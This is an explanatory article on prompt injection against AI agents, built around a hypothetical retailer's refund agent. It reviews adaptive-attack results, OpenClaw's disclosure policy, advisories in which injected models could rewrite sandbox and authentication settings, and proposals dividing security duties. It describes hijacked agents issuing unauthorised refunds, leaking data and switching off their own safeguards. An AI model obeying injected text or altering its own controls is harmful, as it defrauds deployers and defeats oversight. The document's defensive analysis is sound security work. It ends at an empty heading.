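# Prompt injection and AI agents: what frameworks leave out and what external controls can do

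## How injected text becomes an action, and who runs each part

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read or change data, such as a mailbox, an order database or a payment service. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. In the indirect form, the text is in content the agent reads as part of its job, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no login and no contact with the people who run the agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into giving an embarrassing answer, and writes that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem.

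Prompt injection is the problem of the deployer, the person or organisation that configures an agent, gives it credentials and puts it to use. The example throughout is a hypothetical retailer whose support agent reads 2,000 customer emails a day, looks up orders and issues about 300 refunds, none meant to exceed $200. At first, that limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions.

### From model to tool

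The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which names an operation and gives its argument values, for example a refund with an order number and $35. An agent framework, the software that runs the loop between model and tools, reads that text and executes the operation. LangChain, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenClaw are examples.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps. When a message arrives, a module called the gateway gathers the chat history and the list of permitted tools and sends them to the model. If the model selects a tool, OpenClaw runs it and adds the result to the context, the text that the model receives as input. The cycle repeats until the task completes or fails.

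The tool acts with the deployer's credentials. When the refund agent calls the payment service, the service receives a correctly authenticated request from the retailer, and that request looks the same whether an honest complaint or a planted paragraph led to it. Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to act for them. The attacker only has to get the agent to use permissions it already holds. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," a researcher at the security vendor Ox Security says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

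### One injection, step by step

Suppose a customer buys a $900 camera, keeps it, and emails support about a late delivery. The email also contains text that the model treats as an instruction to refund the order in full.

1. The email reaches the mailbox. The mail system can quarantine it or pass it through a detector before the agent reads it, and can keep the original as evidence.
2. The framework places the email in the model's context, next to the retailer's instructions and the list of tools. The retailer settled that list beforehand, which is capability gating. Without a refund tool the agent cannot pay anyone, whatever the email contains.
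3. The model writes a tool call for a $900 refund. No money has moved. Ordinary code between model and tool can compare the amount with $200 and refuse the call. This is per-call authorisation.
4. If the call passes, the framework can hold it at an approval gate until a person or a second model permits it.
5. The tool runs and the payment service receives the request. A ceiling set at the service itself, if the provider offers one, is the last thing that can stop the money.
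6. The result goes back into the context and the loop starts again. The injected text is still there, so the model may next propose to send other customers' order details to an outside address. Egress filtering, which restricts the network destinations the agent's environment can reach, applies here.

The framework and the tools can log every one of these steps, though a log on its own stops nothing.

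These are external controls, meaning that something outside the model enforces them and the model's output cannot change them. It is easy to break the second condition in practice, for example by putting a $200 check in a file that the agent can rewrite. Eykholt and colleagues point out that OpenClaw typically runs with all the user's privileges and leaves its main session outside a sandbox by default. An injection could therefore, in theory, lead the agent to edit its own configuration and switch off security features.

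### Who can change what

Five parties affect how the refund agent behaves. The model developer trains the model and so influences how often it follows injected text, but doesn't know the retailer's refund policy. The framework maintainer decides how the software assembles the context, where a deployer can attach checks and approvals, and which of these checks and approvals are on by default. Many maintainers state that prompt injection alone is not a vulnerability they will fix.

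The tool provider decides what operations a tool offers and what limits it accepts. It also writes the tool description that the model reads, so it could be a source of injection. Many tools now connect to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Between July and October 2026, Ox Security looked at MCP servers among more than 540,000 open-source components. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the servers it had flagged as suspicious. It also found that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code or see when it changes.

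The deployer chooses the tools, supplies the credentials, sets limits and network rules, and decides who approves what. It is the only party that knows the limit is $200. The users in this deployment are support staff, who supervise the agent, and customers, who write to it. Any customer may be the attacker.

In cloud computing, published "shared responsibility" models divide security duties between provider and customer. Eykholt and colleagues complain that agent developers often leave security to the model, through vague prompts, or to end users who cannot judge the risk. For example, when they tested a proprietary coding assistant in 2025, its development team held that a user who tagged an issue for the assistant had consented to any action it took. The testers then showed that an issue could contain instructions that the assistant read but the user never saw.

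### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases largely solved SQL injection by receiving commands and data through separate channels, so they never interpret a customer's name as a command. A language model receives both through one channel, where everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" (word fragments), as Willison puts it.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) shows the same thing in the standard notation for the agent loop. It defines the memory at step *t* as Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁), which combines the earlier memory, the new observation, the last piece of reasoning and the feedback from the last action. The agent then draws its next action from a probability distribution, Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ). The stranger's email enters as part of O and then stays in M with the retailer's instructions. No term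 in the formula records who wrote what. Because the action is a random draw, an injection that failed once may work on the next try.

Developers label the sources and train models to rank the deployer's instructions above text from third parties. This helps, as the test results below show, but the ranking is a learned tendency and nothing enforces it. Harmful text also doesn't have to look like an instruction. A false statement of fact was enough to steer the coding assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested, which compared bug reports with the actual code and often trusted the report when the two disagreed.

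The problem is even harder for a support agent, because the customer's email is supposed to influence what the agent does. "Please refund my order" is both data and a request. The retailer wants the agent to act on it in about 300 cases a day and disregard it in the rest. Telling those cases apart depends on the refund policy and the order record, and the email's wording is little help.

### What attackers achieved against defences, 2025 and 2026

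Until late 2025, the usual way to test a defence was to run a fixed list of known attacks against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker writes a text aimed at a particular defence, sees how far it gets, revises it and tries again. These attacks broke all 12 published defences tested, most with success rates above 90%, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

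Two of the defences changed the prompt, one by marking off trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four detector models that screen for injections, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

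Some of the 12 were defences against jailbreaks, and the attackers had ample computing power and sometimes saw a detector's confidence score, which an outsider would not see. More importantly for a deployer, all 12 try to get a model to recognise or resist bad text. None sets a fixed limit on what a tool may do, so the result is not evidence against a hard $200 ceiling.

The 90% figures no longer hold for the best models. Developers have since trained against adaptive attackers. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests), Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues as a reason not to rely on fixed attack sets. The table shows some of the card's results alongside those from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks by the security vendor PromptArmor.

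| Test | Model | Tries per case | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 / 15 | 3.1% / 20.0% |
| Coding, adaptive attacker (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5, no safeguards | 200 | 0.56% of tries; 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Browser, adaptive attacks (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5, no safeguards | 10 | 3.70% of tries; 11 of 129 scenarios |
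| Same | Claude Opus 5, with safeguards | 10 | 0 |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 | 2.4% |
| PromptArmor | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 7.6% |
| PromptArmor | Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 10.0% |
| PromptArmor | Grok 4.5 | 5 | 91.4% |

The attacker in the test with a 0.56% success rate still broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely know the target deployment and risk being detected if they keep trying. That argument is reasonable for many settings but weaker for a public support address, where an attacker can easily write again and check a bank statement to see whether the attack worked. If 100 of the retailer's 2,000 daily emails carried an injection, and each had the 0.2% chance of success from the first row, about one would succeed every five days. Nobody has measured this agent, so the estimate only gives a sense of scale.

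The zero in the browser test reflects the safeguards in Anthropic's browser product as much as the model. These safeguards combine probes that flag incoming malicious content with a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls. For a retailer that runs Opus 5 in another framework, the relevant row is the one for the model without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated the zero as a possible solution, but noted that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

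Models also tend to do better in their developers' own tests than in outside ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rises from 96.23% to 99.79%, on an evaluation from the same automated red-teaming programme OpenAI uses to train the model. PromptArmor's attacks on Astra succeeded in 7.6% of cases. PromptArmor sells security services, Anthropic and OpenAI sell models, and the tests differ in tasks, attacks and number of tries. A deployer who must plan with one figure should use the worse one.

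Claims about the number of attacks tested deserve little weight. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an academic study in which researchers retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools. New attacks succeeded on up to 47.5% of 40 hard tasks against the version trained on 7,132 attacks, and on up to 27.5% against the version trained on 4,282. The researchers suspect that the larger collection held many rewordings of a few tricks. Their training method cut the success rate of off-the-shelf attacks to under 0.5%, but attackers who kept rewriting for around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the hard tasks.

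### Two rules for dangerous combinations

If some injections will get through, the next question is what a hijacked agent could do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He counts almost any outgoing request as communication, including loading an image or offering a link for someone to click. Vendors who fixed such holes in their own products usually blocked the outgoing communication. A user who combines tools from several suppliers has no vendor to do that, and Willison advises against combining the three capabilities at all.

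The trifecta is about theft of data, and the camera fraud steals none. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers more. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

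An agent that needs all three in the same session, without starting over with a fresh context, should not operate autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta allows an agent to switch configurations mid-session if the switch blocks the attack, for instance by disabling outside communication before the agent accesses internal systems.

The refund agent has all three. Removing [A] would mean reading mail only from trusted senders, which a shop cannot do. Without [B], the agent could not look up an order. That leaves restricting [C], as Meta does in its closest example, a travel assistant that makes bookings, by having a person confirm every reservation or payment. Meta concedes that a user may confirm without checking, and that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

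Starting a new session for each of the 2,000 emails is still worth doing because it keeps one customer's text out of another customer's case. But it does not satisfy the rule, since each session would still read a stranger's email, open the order record and be able to pay out money.

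## What agent frameworks promise and what they exclude

The retailer needs restrictions that still hold when the model follows the wrong instructions, and the framework may provide some of them. The retailer can check the framework's security policy, where the maintainers say which flaws researchers should report and which reports they will close without a fix.

A security boundary is a restriction that a supplier promises to enforce, and crossing it counts as a vulnerability. A deployer can therefore assess any incident by asking whether the attacker crossed a boundary that the supplier had stated. Suppose a retailer's agent has a $200 refund limit that exists only in its instructions, and an injected email leads it to refund $900. The agent used a tool that the retailer had given it, with the retailer's credentials, so the framework worked as its maintainers promised even though the retailer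 lost money. If the framework instead offers a rule that caps argument values, the retailer sets the cap at $200, and injected text still gets a $900 call through, that is a vulnerability the maintainers should fix.

Before relying on a framework, a deployer should find out which restrictions the maintainers call boundaries, whom they assume to be honest, which boundaries are enabled by default, and what they have fixed in the past. OpenClaw is a good case to practise on because its maintainers have published a lot on all four points, including some statements that conflict.

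### OpenClaw's exclusion and its two wordings

OpenClaw's documentation includes "Prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass" in a list headed "Not vulnerabilities by design". A chain is the series of steps from injected text to harm. "Policy" covers the rules on which tools the agent may use, "auth" is the check on who is connecting, and the sandbox is an isolated environment for running tools.

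The exclusion used to be broader. A mirror site keeps dated copies of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026), and the copy of 8 February lists only three exclusions: exposing OpenClaw to the public internet, using it in ways the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks", with no condition attached. On 24 February that entry was still there, but OpenClaw had added a list of common false positives that mentioned injection "without a boundary bypass". Two days later the condition also appeared in the documentation, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026). A later copy of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* has the condition in the list of exclusions too, so the maintainers narrowed the exclusion some time after 24 February.

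Under the February wording, a researcher who used injected text to break out of the sandbox could reasonably have concluded that the maintainers did not want a report. The maintainers now want such reports, as long as the researcher shows which boundary the attack crossed.

OpenClaw's trust page, which describes the project's security programme, includes the sentence "Nothing is out of scope." The February policy sent researchers to that page for reporting instructions, despite its own exclusion. The two statements are easier to reconcile in context, because the sentence on the trust page introduces a list of components the programme covers, including the mobile apps, the plugin marketplace and the documentation, while the exclusion applies to kinds of report. A flaw in the mobile app is in scope, but a report that the model obeyed a malicious web page is not, whichever app the user had open.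 A buyer who read only the trust page would still wrongly conclude that the programme accepts such reports.

### Whom the policy assumes to be honest

OpenClaw's policy describes the model as "not a trusted principal" and advises readers to assume that prompt injection can manipulate it. Under this policy, security has to come from authentication, tool policy, sandboxing, approvals for running commands, and control of the host computer and its configuration.

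OpenClaw's design assumes that the people who operate the agent can be trusted, whether that is one owner with a personal assistant or a group of colleagues who trust each other. If several people can message an agent that has tools, each of them can steer it within its permissions. Keeping their conversations separate helps with privacy but doesn't give each person separate rights. For people who may be hostile to one another, OpenClaw's documentation recommends separate gateways with separate credentials.

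The refund agent doesn't fit this design because its customers are strangers and the retailer cannot run a gateway for each one. The documentation advises treating untrusted users who share an agent as sharing its authority over tools. Every customer who writes to the retailer therefore has some chance of using the agent's power to issue refunds. A retailer that built on OpenClaw anyway would get little help from the policy, which also excludes uses that the documentation advises against.

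The policy also treats some files that the agent can reach as trusted. OpenClaw keeps long-term notes in ordinary memory files, and its maintainers reason that anyone who can edit them is already a trusted operator. As an example of what is out of scope, they describe an attacker who writes malicious content into a memory file that a later search returns. However, the trust page lists reading and writing workspace files among the things agents can do. An injected agent could therefore save a false note, and later sessions would read it as the owner's own. Deployers should restrict write access to these files, because the policy treats them as trusted even though the untrusted model may have written them.

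Plugins are another trusted component. They run inside the gateway process with the same operating-system privileges, and no boundary separates them from the rest of OpenClaw.

### What is on after a fresh installation

OpenClaw's *Security*, the current overview page, describes the defaults as conservative, which is fair for access to the agent. On a regular installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. Group chats use an allowlist.

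The defaults for what the agent can do are much looser. Sandboxing is off, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. An agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and chat services. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent can also run commands on the host without asking anyone, and the maintainers call this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself."

This combination makes some sense for a personal assistant that only its owner can message, though the owner may still ask it to read a hostile web page. It makes much less sense for a support agent, which has to accept customers' emails. The strict defaults then no longer keep strangers' text out, and the loose ones determine what that text can make the agent do.

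According to the trust page, however, OpenClaw by default denies any command that is missing from an allowlist and prompts the user for approval. The page has no date, so the default may have changed since it was written. A deployer can check the configuration of the installed version with the built-in command `openclaw security audit` rather than relying on either page.

Setting names can also mislead. In February 2026 a deployer could tell OpenClaw to run commands in the sandbox while the sandbox was off, and the commands would run directly on the host. The audit warns about this mismatch. Even with the sandbox on, only the tools run inside it, and the gateway stays outside. The maintainers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary".

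A sandbox wouldn't stop the $900 refund either. It protects the computer the agent runs on, but the refund is an ordinary call to a payment service that the agent has permission to use. The table applies the boundary test to what injected text might do if the retailer used OpenClaw.

| What the injected text achieves | Stated boundary crossed? | Likely treatment of a report |
|---|---|---|
| A $900 refund, with the $200 limit only in the agent's instructions | No | Closed without a fix |
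| A command on the host, with the sandbox off | No, this is the documented default | Closed without a fix |
| A false note in a memory file, which a later session reads | No, the policy treats the file as trusted | Closed without a fix |
| A command on the host, despite an active sandbox meant to contain it | Yes | Accepted |
| A change to the sandbox settings through a protected tool | Yes | Accepted, as in two 2026 advisories |

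### Two cases in which an injected model did cross a boundary

OpenClaw gives its agents a tool, also called `gateway`, that can change the gateway's configuration. Only the owner's sessions have access to it. A guard in the code is supposed to stop the model from using the tool to change settings that belong to the operator. The maintainers had to repair that guard twice in spring 2026.

The earlier advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), appeared on 25 April. The guard had missed several protected settings, including sandbox policy, authentication, the choice of plugins and the configuration of MCP servers. A prompt-injected model with access to the tool could change them, and the changes would persist. The attacker could do this without logging in, as long as the owner's agent read the attacker's text during a session in which it had the tool. Eykholt and colleagues had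 described this route as a theoretical possibility.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.20 by extending the list of settings that the model could not change. Ten days after the first advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) reported that the list was incomplete. The maintainers had updated it by hand, and the software had gained new settings faster than they could add them. The missing settings affected command execution, network behaviour and the forwarding of credentials.

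Version 2026.4.23 reversed the logic by using an allowlist. The model may now change a few settings for prompts, models and mentions, and the guard rejects all other changes. If a developer adds a setting and forgets to update the guard, the model still cannot change it.

The first advisory rates its flaw as medium severity and stresses that nobody could take over the gateway remotely without logging in. The second rates its flaw as high and stresses that the model is not trusted and that the guard is the explicit boundary between model and operator. The advisories also use different versions of the standard scoring system, so the difference in ratings is weak evidence of which flaw was worse.

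Both attacks began with injection, and the maintainers treated the result as a vulnerability because it got past a guard they had promised to enforce. Their fixes did not make the model better at recognising malicious text. The same reasoning appears in a third advisory, GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), about a flaw that could send the gateway's credentials to a model-supplied address on the same computer.

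Deployers could avoid the two configuration flaws before anyone fixed them. The February documentation already advised denying the `gateway` tool and the tool for scheduled jobs to any agent that handles untrusted content. An agent without the `gateway` tool cannot use it to change settings that the guard fails to protect. That advice fits the refund agent, which has no reason to change its own configuration.

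### The same test at Google, Microsoft and MCP

Google makes the same distinction for Antigravity, its AI coding tool. It lists data theft through prompt injection as a known issue, which means it already knows about the problem and won't pay for reports of it. But when researchers found a way around Antigravity's secure mode, a stricter setting for the agent, Google patched the flaw and paid them. A victim might lose the same files either way, but Google had offered secure mode as a restriction that users could rely on. Listing a problem as a known issue doesn't mean that it is harmless or will never be fixed.

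Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, shows that a boundary may exist even if no policy states it. In May 2026 Microsoft described flaws that could allow injected text to cause code to run on the machine hosting the agent. The framework is at fault if an argument value in a tool call can become program code, or if a tool can write files where it shouldn't, and a developer who uses the tool as documented cannot be expected to foresee such flaws. Microsoft treated them as vulnerabilities and fixed them.

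The dispute over MCP is harder. Its software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to add MCP to their products, can start a tool server on the local machine by running a command from the application's configuration. Ox Security argues that this is a design flaw, because some applications let outsiders influence the configuration and therefore choose the command. Under the boundary test, the SDK behaves as promised, because the function is meant to run the configured command, but an application that lets a stranger edit that command does not.

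According to Ox Security's paraphrase of Anthropic's replies, Anthropic, which created MCP, regards the behaviour as expected and leaves developers to filter commands. This account needs some care because Ox Security is the other party to the dispute. It also combines the position that the function is meant to start a program with the much broader claim that every downstream developer is responsible for checking the command. Someone could accept the first and still think the SDK should ship with a safer default. Anthropic's own publications are a better source for deployers who want to know what it undertakes to enforce.

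### How common the exclusion is

The best survey of AI vendors' disclosure policies is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), by Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh. They took 264 vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They then sorted the policies' contents into categories, and two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages to check that they agreed.

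Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model providers did best. About half mentioned AI, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

The researchers also counted how often policies put each kind of AI problem in or out of scope.

| Kind of problem | Mentions | In scope |
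|---|---|---|
| Violated security goals, such as unauthorised access to data | 32 | 29 (91%) |
| Model extraction (copying a proprietary model) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 (27%) |

The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection is based on only 14 mentions, so it doesn't show that most vendors accept such reports. Ten of the 264 vendors accepted them, which is under 4%, and most of the others had not addressed the matter. Four exclusions are too few to show how common exclusion is. The data also end in August 2025, before OpenClaw's rise, and the sample mixes model providers, applications and data platforms, so the study is not a sound measure of what agent frameworks do.

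The first row of the table is more useful. Vendors almost always accept a report that someone read another customer's data or acted without authorisation, whatever technique the attacker used. Piao and colleagues call this the outcome-oriented view, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether the attacker triggered it through SQL injection or a language model. OpenClaw's February wording excluded the technique itself, but its current wording is close to the outcome-oriented view.

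Some vendors consider harm as well as security boundaries. One policy in the study accepts a report only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. Under such a rule, the $900 refund might well count, although it bypasses no login or sandbox. Two vendors can therefore both put "injection with real impact" in scope and still disagree about whether the refund qualifies. A deployer comparing frameworks has to check whether each vendor defines "impact" as a loss or a crossed boundary.

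### Whether maintainers are right to exclude it

Maintainers who exclude injection argue first that they have nothing to patch, because the weakness lies in the model, which they usually didn't train. OpenAI's disclosure policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, uses the phrase "cannot be fixed directly" for some excluded issues. Maintainers can't directly fix the model's tendency to obey injected text, but they can fix some of what follows, as OpenClaw's two repairs to its configuration guard show. The argument therefore supports excluding injection that crosses no boundary, but not the flat exclusion that OpenClaw had in February.

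Prompt injection reports are also hard to act on. A researcher may send in an email and a transcript in which the agent obeyed it, but the agent can refuse when the maintainer tries the same email, because the model's output varies from run to run. Even if the attack works, the maintainer has no line of code to correct and no way to tell when the problem is solved. In the Edinburgh study, five vendors cited poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI issues, and eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact. OpenClaw has no budget for rewards and its maintainers complain about the volume of findings from automated scanners, so they have good reason to want reports that name a security boundary.

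The drawback of such a rule is that it filters out reports that a boundary is missing. If twenty people show that injected text can make an agent misuse the same tool, the maintainers probably ought to add a restriction, but under the rule they would close each report individually. A separate queue for suggestions would help. OpenClaw already classes some reports as "hardening findings", for example those showing only that the model can see quoted messages from people not on the allowlist. Google runs a separate reporting programme for abuse risks.

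The maintainers' best argument is that the deployer sets the permissions. Only the retailer knows its refund limit, so no framework developer could have built it in. But this argument does not cover the maintainers' own choices, such as letting a fresh installation run commands without confirmation.

The main objection is that if only stated boundaries count, a supplier can reduce its vulnerability count by stating fewer boundaries. OpenClaw's maintainers would reply that they document their defaults, that constant approval prompts would make a personal assistant tiresome, and that they publish a stricter configuration. That configuration is useful because it denies command execution and turns off the tools that change settings. But the reply depends on people reading accurate documentation, and two of the project's own pages disagree about command execution.

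It also depends on deployers who can judge what they read, and Eykholt and colleagues doubt that many can. OpenClaw's audit command helps in part. It warns when a configuration seems to serve several users although the software assumes one, which would be useful to the retailer. Its automatic repair is deliberately narrow. It tightens group access and file permissions and restores the masking of secrets in logs, but it leaves the sandbox off. A beginner could easily run the repair and wrongly assume the agent is now safe.

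The last objection is that when a shared component leaves a danger to its users, each of them has to find it and write the same check, and some never will. This part of Ox Security's complaint about MCP holds up even if the SDKs work as designed. The usual reply is that only the application knows which commands are legitimate, so a central filter would either let too much through or break legitimate uses. That is a fair point against a fixed list of forbidden commands, but a weaker one against a default that refuses everything until the developer names what the application needs. OpenClaw's second repair was of that kind, and it protected everyone who installed the update, including people who had never heard of the flaw.

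On balance, the conditional exclusion is a sensible rule for sorting reports if the boundaries are explicit and the strict settings are the default. OpenClaw meets the first condition fairly well but not the second, so a deployer has to switch on much of the protection before the maintainers' promise covers anything. Even then, the promise would not cover the $200 limit, which the maintainers don't know about.

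## Who takes on the excluded duties

If a framework's maintainers close the report about the $900 refund without a fix, someone else has to prevent the next such refund. In 2026 several organisations proposed ways to divide that work, and most borrowed the idea from cloud computing.

### The cloud model and where it stops fitting

When companies began moving their systems to rented data centres, they often didn't know whether they or the provider would be responsible for a breach. The industry's solution was the shared responsibility model, which Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* summarises. The provider secures the hardware and the software that divides it among customers. The customer secures what it puts there, including data, user accounts and settings. Customers who rent bare machines have the most to secure, those who rent a managed platform have less,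 and those who use finished software have the least. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, gives an example from June 2017, when a misconfigured Amazon storage area at Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records. Amazon offered working access controls, but the customer hadn't turned them on.

One wrong setting caused that leak, and one party controlled the setting. Responsibility for the camera refund is harder to assign because the retailer had connected a mail service, a model, a framework and a payment service, and every supplier can show that its own part worked as documented.

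A cloud provider promises to keep one customer out of another's data, whereas a model developer can only report how often its model resists injection in tests. Writing down who is responsible for what is still a good practice to borrow from the cloud, but a single division of duties between provider and customer doesn't settle who should have stopped the refund.

### Who wrote the five proposals

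The most detailed proposal is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May. The contributors include employees of Cisco, Intel and Meta, and the reviewers include employees of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell. All the employers listed in the framework are technology suppliers. The framework also lists what suppliers gain from clear boundaries, including faster sales and lower support costs.

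The Frontier Model Forum followed on 3 June with *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The Forum's members are large AI developers that sell models, and several also sell agents and the software that runs them. They benefit if customers feel safe enough to adopt agents and if no single supplier carries the whole risk.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that offers training and certificates, published *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* on 22 June 2026. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), it also plans assessor training and new entries in a public registry for 2027. A detailed list of controls gives the alliance more to teach and certify.

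Anthropic made its proposal in a letter of 9 March, replying to a January request from NIST, the US standards agency, for comments on agent security to inform voluntary guidelines. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counts more than 80 substantive replies. The letter is therefore one opinion among many, and it has no official standing. Anthropic, which sells models and agents, asks the government for "facilitation over prescription", meaning shared tests and information instead of required designs.

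The fifth division comes from Microsoft's safety guidance for developers who use Agent Framework. It is the only one of the five in which a framework supplier describes its own product. Microsoft benefits both from wide use of the framework and from telling users plainly what the framework will not do for them.

Few companies like the retailer appear on this list. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but deployers have reason to remember it when suppliers agree that a job belongs to deployers.

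### What they ask of each party

The table compares what each proposal expects from three parties. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the access that its task needs.

| Proposal | Model developer | Framework supplier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and documents known weaknesses | Has "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution | Decides what data the agent may reach and maintains incident procedures |
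| Frontier Model Forum | Has ongoing work to do on injection defences | Appears in the list of parties, with no duty | Can use sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring, input checks and, where appropriate, logs |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Holds some of 247 control objectives | Probably holds some too, as "orchestrated service provider" | As "Agent Owner", answers for everything the agent does |
| Anthropic | Has work to do on robustness | No duty stated | Sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring, input checks and logs, in proportion to the risk |
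| Microsoft | No duty stated; the developer should distrust the model's output | Supplies building blocks, including an approval mechanism | Validates tool arguments, configures tools, secures connections and sets limits |

All five documents leave the deployer with a large share of the excluded duties, and none relies on the model developer alone to solve the problem. The Frontier Model Forum brief's sentence on deployers closely follows one in Anthropic's letter, which the brief cites elsewhere, so those two documents count as roughly one opinion on this point.

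CoSAI works through a case similar to the retailer's, in which an injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a database. It divides responsibility among four parties. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness, and the cloud platform for isolating its tenants from one another. The application developer should have built input checks and access controls, and the deploying organisation should have decided which data the chatbot could reach. A retailer that builds its own agent is both application developer and deploying organisation, so it has the responsibilities of two of the four parties.

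The framework supplier is missing from that case, and the proposals disagree most about its role. CoSAI gives framework suppliers primary responsibility for safe tool execution and application developers a supporting role. Microsoft's guidance nearly reverses these roles. Its Agent Framework runs every tool without approval unless the developer requires it, and the developer has to check the arguments. Microsoft also leaves limits on input length and request rates to the developer, because it doesn't know what is reasonable for a given use. That reason doesn't apply to approvals, since Microsoft advises developers to require them for tools that make purchases or send messages and could have made that the default.

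CoSAI's text is also inconsistent on this point. A table in its appendix makes the application developer accountable for an application's safety systems and gives the framework supplier only a supporting role. Another part of the appendix lists frameworks and guardrails among the duties of customers who run AI software on rented machines. A retailer that downloads OpenClaw and installs it on a rented server is in that position. CoSAI's "primary responsibility" therefore probably applies to companies that run an agent platform for their customers and does little for anyone who relies on a free download.

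CoSAI also states that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party", but breaks this rule for the most independent agents. It grades autonomy from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where they only review afterwards. If staff step in only for exceptions, the refund agent is at level 4. At that level, CoSAI makes the framework supplier and the application developer share accountability. Each can then wait for the other to act, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

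The Cloud Security Alliance avoids this by naming one Agent Owner, whose accountability is "ultimate, non-delegable". For the refund agent, that is almost certainly the retailer. This is harsh on a company that can't inspect the model, but it gives an injured customer one party to approach. A deployer should plan on being ultimately accountable, as the alliance assumes, and use CoSAI's division of duties when negotiating with suppliers, because CoSAI lists what to ask each of them for.

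Some accounts of Anthropic's position go further than Anthropic did. Pik, drawing on the letter and a later Anthropic paper, writes that three of the four layers of agent security belong to the deploying organisation. The letter describes four layers (the model, its tools, the harness that runs the loop, and the agent's environment) but doesn't assign responsibility for them. In its own products, Anthropic supplies the harness as well as the model, including the permission prompts. Pik co-founded Backslash, which sells monitoring for the three layers he assigns to deployers.

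Logging creates a more practical conflict. CoSAI wants records of every tool call with its argument values, plus the agent's reasoning where available. Microsoft warns developers not to turn on function call logging in production, because the setting that records calls and results also records the full text of messages, which may contain personal data. The retailer can satisfy both by having the refund tool write its own short record of the order number, amount and time.

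### Duties that nobody accepts

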